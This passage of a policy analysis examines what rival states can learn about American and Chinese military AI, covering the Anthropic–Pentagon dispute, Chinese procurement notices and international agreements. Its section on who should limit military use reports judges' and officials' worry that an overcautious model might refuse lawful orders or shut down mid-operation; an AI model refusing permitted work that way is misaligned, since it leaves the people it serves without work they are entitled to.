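A foreign government can learn from the order that Washington considers some models dangerous enough to test in secret, and that the NSA may see them before anyone abroad. It can also learn from how companies release their models. When a company first releases a model to a few partners at the government's request, as OpenAI did, the model has probably done well on cyber tests. A slow launch that the company doesn't attribute to a government request is weaker evidence, because companies also delay products for commercial reasons.

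Classifying the scores mainly gives the United States a head start, because once a company sells a model widely, foreign specialists can often obtain access and run their own tests. How the agencies use the model in the meantime is harder to discover. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in software that both American hospitals and the Chinese navy use. Officials could tell the manufacturer, which would protect both countries, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into Chinese systems. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as directing agencies to assess models for both defensive and offensive operations.

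Much of the order is defensive. It creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and it offers help to rural hospitals and local utilities. It also requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models it receives early. Those limits may forbid agencies to use a model to attack anyone during the 30 days, or they may only protect the developer's trade secrets. A rival state cannot know which, so a cautious one will assume that attacks are not banned.

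Publishing the limits on use would not reveal the tests or the scores. The case for keeping the tests secret is stronger, since a hostile government could learn from them which attacks American officials fear most. But Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the later one in Lawfare, argues that the secrecy does not reassure the public, allies "or even adversaries". Conner's main concern is that a president could use the system to punish companies or help political friends, and he mentions adversaries only in passing.

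### The Anthropic dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to remove every restriction on use and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The order was part of the same strategy memo in which he accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment".

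Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company believed AI made things possible "that existing law was not written to address".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated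 Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating, and emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and two courts reached different results:

- **California.** On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under a 2010 law, which defines supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had not given it a fair hearing beforehand. She also wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.
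- **Washington.** On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

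The second designation therefore still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

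### What the dispute made public

The court record contains more about the military's terms for using Claude than any transparency law had required Anthropic or the Pentagon to publish. In an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court wrote that the military had used Claude "in connection with various military operations". Other details came from emails, contract terms and press reports that the parties gave the courts.

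| What became public | How it came out | What outsiders still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| The military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | Evidence from Anthropic | Whether an agency used Claude in an attack, and on whom |
| The terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Public statements and court evidence | Whether the Pentagon kept to them |
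| Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivery | Evidence that the government did not rebut | What controls the Pentagon uses instead |
| Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 | Press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court | What Claude did in the operation |
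| The agency that maintains American nuclear warheads told teams to pause work using Anthropic's AI | Internal government messages | What the work was |
| The Pentagon wants "any lawful use" terms from every AI supplier | Hegseth's January memo | Which uses it has in mind |

The entry on nuclear warheads became public by chance. After Trump's order, agencies hurried to show that they had stopped using Claude, and their messages became evidence in the California case. One came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. The agency's work with Claude could have been anything from weapons research to testing whether Claude would help a terrorist build a bomb. A rival that found the message would learn of a link between Claude and a nuclear agency but not whether it mattered, and might become more worried.

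In the Venezuelan case, too, the public never learned whether Claude had helped to plan a raid or summarised some reports. Michael and Anthropic argued at length about questions that an Anthropic executive had asked about the operation. Michael wrote that the questions had raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use.

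A foreign analyst can trust the undisputed facts in a lawsuit more than a government's voluntary declaration, because each side has a reason to expose the other's false statements and neither was trying to impress Beijing. But a lawsuit covers only what the parties disagree about, and this one concerned a single supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's collapsed, and rival states know about OpenAI's contract largely from its two parties and from Anthropic, a competitor. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater".

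The designation may also discourage other companies from speaking out. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chill on professional debate. In her dissent in Washington, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that fears the label will accept the terms quietly, and outsiders will not learn what they are.

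### How a rival might read it

News of the dispute reached Chinese readers quickly. In April, the state-run China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) described a disagreement over using Claude in "fully autonomous weapons" and possibly to watch American citizens. The article does not show what Chinese officials concluded.

Rival states could take the Pentagon's demand as a sign of intent. A government that insists on the right to use AI for lethal autonomous warfare, and punishes a company for refusing, might be planning to do it. The Pentagon denied this. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the radio station WFMD reported. The demand alone doesn't show which is true, because a defence ministry with no such plans might still refuse to let a supplier restrict it.

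Bayes' rule illustrates how little a rival can learn from the demand. Suppose 80% of hostile states and 60% of benign ones would insist on the same clause (both figures are invented). A rival that began with a 40% estimate that the United States was hostile would raise it to about 47%.

A rival could also conclude that the United States had removed a limit on its own forces. That is true in a narrow sense, since Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare will no longer apply if the Pentagon replaces Claude with a model that has no such ban. But the ban was already weak because it covered only one company's models, Anthropic could not enforce it technically, and the Pentagon's own directive permitted autonomous weapons after senior review. The ban on surveilling Americans did not protect foreigners.

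Offensive cyber operations attracted much less attention than the surveillance of Americans, although they matter more to a rival. The two sides did not argue about these operations, because Anthropic's terms already allowed them. A Chinese official who followed only the public argument could easily miss that the company best known for restricting military use had approved the use of its model to break into foreign networks. The court's order includes this fact in a single sentence.

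The Pentagon's legal arguments may be the most troubling part for a government that fears an accident. In his memo, Michael describes AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warns that their behaviour could drift. In May Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. If so, whatever replaces Claude has the same weaknesses. The press reports on Maven in Iran date from March, after Michael wrote his memo. A rival could reasonably infer that American forces use AI in combat even though their own officials consider it unpredictable.

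### Who should limit military use

The government's central argument is about authority. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to telephone the company for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier that the armed forces depend on "reserv[ing] control over lawful military uses".

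The danger of a sudden failure persuaded the appeals court. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). NSPM-11's supplier clause addresses the same danger.

Anthropic replied that it had never sought to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had not objected to any particular operation. He presented the two bans as advice from the people who best understood how the models fail. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy, or that it could access a model after delivery.

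On that evidence, the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle seems poorly founded. The appeals court was more persuasive in noting that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. An overcautious new model might refuse a lawful order, although the Pentagon's tests should catch many such refusals before the model enters service.

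The argument about authority is more convincing for surveillance than for weapons. An aircraft manufacturer that refuses to certify a plane for a manoeuvre that might tear its wings off is not making military policy. Anthropic's main objection to autonomous warfare was also about reliability. Its objection to mass surveillance rested partly on reliability but also on a belief about Americans' rights, and elected legislators have a better claim to decide questions about those rights.

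A rival state has little reason to rely on a supplier's restrictions in either case. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, so a ban in one company's contract could end when that contract ends. A public law that applied to every supplier would be harder to evade, and foreign governments could read it without waiting for a lawsuit to reveal it.

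## China: rules for public AI services and secrecy about military use

China's AI rules require as little disclosure about military use as European and American ones, but they hardly need an exemption. The EU's AI Act covers nearly all AI but excludes the armed forces, while China's main rules cover only services offered to the public, not software that a ministry or an army runs for itself. A separate law on state secrets protects information about the military. Foreign analysts have still learned a good deal about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, wants from AI, because it advertises for suppliers on the open internet.

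### Rules that start with the public

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover "the use of generative AI technologies to provide services to the public" in mainland China. Under Article 2, they do not apply to companies, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The article does not mention the armed forces, but an army needs no exemption to run a language model on its own network, because it is not serving the public.

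This scope also leaves out much harmless government work. In the earlier example, a company sells one model to a hospital, a border agency and an air force. Anyone in the world could look up the hospital's product in the EU database. In China, all three products would fall outside the 2023 measures if only the customers' own staff used them.

The measures mostly address what people in China read and watch. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism. Under Article 17, only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms.

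The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file data. Article 2 applies them to "online information service providers" already covered by three earlier sets of rules, including the 2023 measures. The draft excluded organisations that do not serve the mainland public, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*. The final text omits this exclusion, but limiting the scope to providers covered by the earlier rules has much the same effect.

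China does have short military exemptions in the general laws behind these measures. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI but did not change this arrangement.

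### What the algorithm registry publishes

Companies file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which publishes lists of them. Each entry contains the names of the company, product and algorithm, and a brief description of what the algorithm does. The first list, from August 2022, had 30 entries. According to the entry for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, the algorithm estimates users' interests from their clicks, comments and likes. Companies also submit a longer self-assessment, which the regulator does not publish. Under Article 19 of the 2023 measures, inspectors can demand details of a model's training data and algorithms, but they must keep state and commercial secrets confidential.

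The registry describes public products and does not list a company's other customers. The 2023 measures apply to DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, because the Chinese company offers it to the public. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA has also asked suppliers to deploy DeepSeek's models. A foreign reader could not learn this from the chatbot's filing, just as they could not learn about Maven from a public description of Claude.

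### The State Secrets Law

The National People's Congress' revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) took effect in May 2024. Under Article 13, secrets include matters concerning "the building of national defense and activities of the armed forces" if a leak might harm national security or interests. Science and technology is a separate category. Article 15 lets the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, define the scope of military secrets.

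The commission already had these powers before the 2024 revision, under the version of the law translated in HRIC's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010). WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original broad definition of a secret. The main additions concern information that is not obviously secret. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* highlights a new Article 64 on "work secrets", a poorly defined category of information that is not a state secret but still needs protection. The revised law also requires agencies to guard against leaks from combining separate pieces of data.

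Both additions could reduce how much the PLA publishes about AI. An officer who is unsure whether a notice is sensitive now has another reason to withhold it, even if no single line in it is secret. Article 4 requires agencies to disclose what other laws say they must, but the main AI rules do not require disclosure of military use.

### How researchers study procurement notices

The PLA publishes some of its requirements because it wants to buy from companies outside the traditional defence industry. One military procurement site opened in January 2015 partly to help private firms enter the defence market, according to International Business Times' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has used these procurement documents for years. In 2021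 it concluded from an earlier set of contracts that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the American military.

Two later CSET studies cover January 2023 to December 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts. Probasco and colleagues used more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which military units describe what they want to buy.

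The researchers found the requests by searching a larger collection of procurement documents for terms such as "neural network" and "face recognition", then using a language model to identify which documents concerned AI. They also used the model to translate the documents and extract details of each project. They checked a sample of its work. They then read a large subset of the requests themselves, consulting the Chinese text and concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

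The requests include three of the four military uses that matter most to a rival:

| Use | What the PLA asked for | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and early warning | The study describes no request | Whether AI has any role |
| Finding launchers, submarines and leaders | Software to recognise submarines from sonar, and data on underwater noise and temperature | Whether any of it can track American submarines |
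| Offensive cyber operations | A simulator for tricking people into revealing information, and tests of encryption methods | Whether the purpose is attack or defence |
| Autonomous weapons and recommended targets | Software to find and track ships and ground targets, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once | Whether a human approves each attack |

Other requests concerned satellites, facial recognition and predicting political unrest. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that could replace faces in videos and draw on material in at least ten languages. China's labelling rules would not normally apply to such a system, because a military unit that makes videos for its own operations is not an online service provider.

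### What the notices miss

The collection contains no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. Many projects were small and due within three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. McFaul and colleagues found values for 2,090 of the contracts in their sample, totalling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. Even if China spent only $250 billion a year on its military, these contracts would make up about 0.1% of two years' spending. The notices are better evidence of what the PLA wants from commercial suppliers than of its most important programmes.

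A request also does not prove that anyone built a working system. Some of the wording is ambiguous, since the Chinese term for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects. Probasco and colleagues sometimes included projects when it was unclear whether they used AI, particularly cyber and space projects. They did not count requests by technique or task because many did not fit neatly into one category. The requests therefore show that the PLA repeatedly sought help finding submarines, but not what share of its AI effort this represents.

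Despite these gaps, the notices are better evidence than a speech written for foreigners. A supplier needs an accurate description to build the right product, so a false notice would waste the PLA's own time and money. But now that foreign researchers study the notices publicly, the PLA has more reason to remove revealing ones or add misleading ones.

This openness has not reassured American analysts. Probasco and colleagues interpret the requests as an effort to overcome American advantages at sea and in space, and recommend that the United States invest in deception and countering Chinese sensors. They also recommend talks with China on AI that advises commanders, to reduce the risk of miscalculation. *China's Military AI Wish List* also found requests for advanced American chips. Two of its three authors, McFaul and Bresnick, returned to this evidence in *The National Security Case for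 Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

A separate study by the data company WireScreen counted 540 PLA requests for specific models of AI chips and computing equipment between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half were for two Nvidia chips under American export controls, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that publishing these requests helped Washington argue for tighter restrictions.

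### Whether access has narrowed

Outsiders can no longer find the 2023 and 2024 requests online. Probasco and colleagues say this is one reason they do not cite individual documents, so their quotations are hard for other researchers to check.

The PLA was still using its procurement website in December 2025, when it posted an appeal there for information about irregular purchasing in the air force, according to The Star's *China’s military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption* (2025). C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) analysed Chinese procurement contracts dated as late as 15 January 2026, including purchases of 56 restricted American-designed chips by universities and research institutes. These contracts show that some procurement records remained available, but they do not show that the PLA was publishing as many detailed requests as before.

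The military also barred a tender agency for storing confidential purchasing documents on unprotected computers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets*.

People outside China also have trouble reaching many of its civilian government websites. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official sites through connections in 14 countries and found more than half inaccessible. Only about 10% of the sites showed clear signs of deliberate blocking, and most of the other failures seemed to come from poor network connections. One motive for blocking may be fear of foreign intelligence work. Brussee cites a 2018 article on the website of China's secrecy agency, which warned that big data blurs the line between confidential and ordinary information. The United States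 also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some of its government and military sites.

### What Beijing says about military AI

China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN arms-control conference in December 2021. The paper called on states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. It did not describe any Chinese system.

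Four years later, the government returned to the subject in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The paper promises that humans will bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", but it does not define "relevant" or "control". It says China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" but confirms that the country is developing military AI to meet its defence needs. It mentions specific military uses, such as drone swarms, only when describing recent regional conflicts, and it identifies no Chinese system, unit or task.

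The nuclear chapter describes improvements to early warning and to command and control, but it too leaves out whether AI contributes to either. A foreign government worried about a false alarm would have to rely on the commitment to human control that Xi made with Biden, which does not cover warning software. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that the white paper gives only a limited view of why China is expanding its nuclear forces.

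This brevity reflects a Chinese view of what transparency is for. According to the white paper, nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and "transparency in intentions and policies" is the most useful kind at present. Applied to AI, this view would challenge the claim that a rival most needs to know about end uses. The view has some merit because a list of a country's targeting systems would not show whether it planned to attack, but a stated intention is even harder to check than such a list.

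China has given other countries military information that they could check. In September 2024 it notified some countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and their radars and satellites could confirm the launch. Outsiders have no comparable way to see a military unit start using a new AI model.

In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) argues that China was never likely to disclose detailed information about its nuclear arsenal, and doubts that such disclosure would necessarily have been desirable. A country with fewer weapons than its rival could make a first strike against itself more tempting by revealing where its weapons are or what weaknesses they have.

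### What each side can see

Washington and Beijing can see different parts of each other's military AI. The United States publishes more about its rules than China does. Chinese analysts can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, follow bills through Congress and study the court record on Claude, but they cannot look up which American units use AI to track submarines.

American analysts have no comparable Chinese directive, and no public record of Chinese legislators or judges questioning the PLA about AI. They have learned more from PLA procurement notices, which describe particular sonar and satellite projects but not the rules that would govern the finished systems. Beijing can also find some American procurement requests. Probasco and colleagues cite one from the US Navy for software that combines data from different sources.

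Beijing probably has a clearer view of American military AI than Washington has of China's. American companies, courts, journalists and members of Congress can contradict the Pentagon in public, so a Chinese analyst can compare several accounts of the same programme. An American analyst who finds a Chinese notice often has nothing to compare it with, and may not be able to find it again.

The PLA also wants to read foreign publications more efficiently. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools to translate English and to collect policy changes, laboratory research and think-tank reports from abroad. Some tools would use this material to predict events and help commanders plan a response. Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may need new ways to send signals if Chinese leaders come to rely on such systems. An American statement meant to reassure Beijing might reach Chinese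 officials as a machine-written summary that omits the qualifications that made it credible.

### Whether openness should wait for China

This imbalance gives opponents of unilateral disclosure a serious argument. If the United States described more of its military AI, the PLA could combine this information with its other intelligence to look for systems to disrupt. Washington would get nothing in return for information it could have traded for Chinese disclosures. Beijing might not even be reassured, since it could suspect that the Pentagon had published only its harmless programmes.

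The argument for secrecy is strongest for information that helps an enemy fight, such as the names of suppliers or the performance of submarine tracking. Chinese officials can make the same argument for their own secrecy, and can cite American analysts' use of the procurement notices as evidence.

That argument is much weaker for rules that protect both countries from accidents. Suppose the Pentagon announced that no AI system could raise a missile alarm without confirmation from a separate sensor. The PLA would gain little military advantage from this, but Chinese leaders might have less reason to fear a mistaken American launch. If that made them less inclined to put their own forces on alert to launch at short notice, Americans would be safer too, even if China published nothing.

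China could believe such a rule fairly easily, but would learn almost nothing from it about whether the United States planned a deliberate attack. A promise of human control over nuclear launch has the same limit.

Washington could therefore publish its safeguards against accidents now and save more revealing facts for an exchange. For example, it might disclose how many of its AI systems recommend targets if Beijing published its own procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Each side would learn something it doesn't currently know, although neither could easily verify what the other disclosed.

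## International AI agreements and the exclusion of military use

The United States and China could exchange information about their military AI through an international agreement. Several agreements and UN bodies already deal with AI, but the broadest ones exclude military use, as most domestic transparency laws do. Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings, where they have mostly agreed on principles and have not told each other what they use AI for.

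### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September 2024 it opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature, and countries outside Europe can also join. The treaty, a framework convention (Council of Europe, 2024), requires each party to keep AI systems consistent with human rights. Article 8 calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", but each government decides what is adequate and may rely on existing laws.

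Article 3 contains two security exemptions. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty altogether.

The national-security exemption is therefore optional. A government could, for example, choose to apply the convention to an intelligence agency's translation software. It could not apply the convention to a missile-warning system, although it could pass a domestic law with the same rules. Article 3(2) still requires security activities to comply with international law, including human rights law, and to respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) has no such condition, though the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that other international law still covers military AI.

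The defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention takes its wording from the organisation's founding statute, which keeps defence out of its work. As with the EU's AI Act, the exclusion reflects a limit on the institution's powers more than a judgment about what armies need to keep secret.

The Explanatory Report interprets the national-security exemption fairly narrowly. The exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity protects national security, so the convention still covers a hospital's use of a general-purpose model even if a spy agency uses the same model. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Critics doubt that governments will apply the exemption so narrowly. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", and ECNL's *Closing the national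 security gap in AI policy and regulation* concludes from a review of court rulings that governments can easily stretch the definition of national security. Both papers are concerned with people's rights, but narrowing the definition would do little for a rival state because Article 3(4) would still exclude the armed forces.

Article 25 of the convention provides for the parties to exchange information about AI's risks and its effects on human rights, including any that emerge during research. If the article also covered defence, a rival could learn from similar exchanges about military accidents which systems had failed and how.

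Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists twenty states and the EU as signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and Ukraine. China and Russia had not signed, so even without its exemptions, the convention would not oblige the United States and China, or Ukraine and Russia, to disclose anything to each other.

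The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by the Council's member states, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU ratified it in May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council's November list contains no others. The convention is therefore unlikely to enter into force before April 2027.

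The EU intends to carry out the convention entirely through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Article 3(2) lets a party choose whether to leave out national-security activities, but the EU's proposal to join, reproduced by EU Monitor, treats them as "excluded from the scope of the Convention".

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. A scientific panel of 40 experts writes a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks, and governments discuss it and other topics at a yearly Global Dialogue of up to two days. Unlike the convention, the dialogue is open to every UN member, so American, Chinese and Russian officials could all attend. But the founding resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits the work of both bodies to "the non‑military domain".

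Negotiators tightened this limit over the summer of 2025. The United Nations' second revised draft (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel and the dialogue. The United Nations' third revised draft (2025) applied the limit to the resolution itself, stating that it "does not touch" the military development or use of AI. A panel member could still have argued that this restricted the resolution but not the panel's research. The United Nations' fourth revised draft (2025), from July, removed that ambiguity by extending the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly adopted this wording.

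It is unclear which governments asked for these changes. The wording of the second draft suggests they were made partly because the bodies came from an agreement limited to civilian matters. Governments already discussing military AI elsewhere may also have wanted to keep that subject separate from civilian AI. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human-rights organisation, objected that the limit risked excluding many dual-use systems that clearly affect human rights.

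If the exclusion covers general-purpose models that armies have adopted, the panel will have little left to study, since nearly every leading model could serve an army. A more workable reading would let the panel assess what a model can do, such as find flaws in software, but not how an army uses it. The panel could then give Washington and Beijing a shared account of AI's capabilities. That might calm a government that had overestimated them, but it would not help either side learn what the other was doing with its models.

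Excluding military use did not win American support for the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The panel nevertheless presented a preliminary report at the UN's first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July. The dialogue's permanent topics include the transparency and human oversight of AI systems, but only for non-military uses.

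### Twenty middle powers

National-security exemptions are also common in countries that host no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks at 19 such states and the EU for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. The sample ranges from Kenya and Peru to Japan and includes the nuclear-armed states France, the United Kingdom and India.

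Schwab and colleagues deliberately left defence and national security out of their mapping of twenty jurisdictions, partly because AI laws there frequently exempt both. They give the AI Act as the clearest example and write that comparable exemptions "recur across the sample", without counting them. The mapping is therefore good evidence that such exemptions are common, but not that all twenty jurisdictions have them.

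Their other reason was that governments often do not publish the rules they apply to military AI, so no amount of searching can confirm that a rule does not exist. For civilian AI, the researchers could record a "confirmed absence" after searching official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites and asking an outside expert to check the result.

A foreign government faces the same problem, though its spies may find rules that researchers cannot. Even a good intelligence service would struggle to prove that another state had no secret rule on a subject such as AI in missile warning. A cautious planner would assume there was none. But as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a government's silence is weak evidence that it has no such rule when most governments are silent.

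The same study found that these jurisdictions' bans target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what the AI can do. Civilian regulators' emphasis on end use supports the view that end use is worth knowing, although regulators want the information to prevent harm and a rival wants it to judge intentions.

South Korea, one of the twenty jurisdictions, has a typical exemption. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. "Solely" resembles "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act, but the decree gives the South Korean government more say over which systems qualify. Despite the exemption, South Korea has been one of the most active governments in the separate talks on military AI.

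### The separate talks on military AI

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it accept good practices such as legal reviews, senior oversight, testing and training, and agree to release appropriate information about how they carry these out. They decide what is appropriate, and they do not have to list any military use of AI. The declaration might still have grown into regular reporting, because it gave governments a reason to describe their procedures to one another. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

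South Korea and the Netherlands started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in the same year. Representatives of about 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a non-binding text at the first summit in The Hague, according to *China, US and other nations want limits on military AI*. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. The declaration mainly covers human responsibility for weapons, clear command structures, risk assessments and training, according to Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit*. A government could accept all 20 of its principles without disclosing any of its military AI systems.

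The American and Chinese refusals to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI reveal little about either state's intentions, though they can look like evidence of bad ones. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays an article by Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, who attributed the American refusal mainly to a wish to protect a lead in military AI. An American journalist could have explained China's refusal the same way. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" terms is similarly weak evidence of intentions.

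The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law applies to the technology and stresses responsible use, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace* (2024). A second resolution, 80/58, called a meeting in Geneva, which ran for three days in June 2026. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges, but reached no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

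The table also includes the Assembly's separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, which came closest to requesting disclosure. In it, the Assembly asked for policies and safeguards but not for a list of uses.

| Measure | What it asks governments to do | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Affirm principles and release some information about carrying them out | Launched it, then suspended its work | Has not endorsed it | Has not endorsed it |
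| The Hague summit (2023) | Affirm principles | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not take part |
| Seoul summit (2024) | Affirm principles | Endorsed | Did not sign | Not invited |
| A Coruña summit (2026) | Affirm principles | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not invited |
| Resolution 80/58 (2025) | Discuss military AI | Voted against and stayed away | Voted in favour and attended | Voted against but attended |
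| Resolution on nuclear command (2025) | Publish policies on human control and voluntarily describe safeguards | Voted against | Abstained | Voted against |

Many of these talks are still at an early stage. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that diplomats in 2025 were often still agreeing on terms and identifying concerns rather than devising ways to address them.

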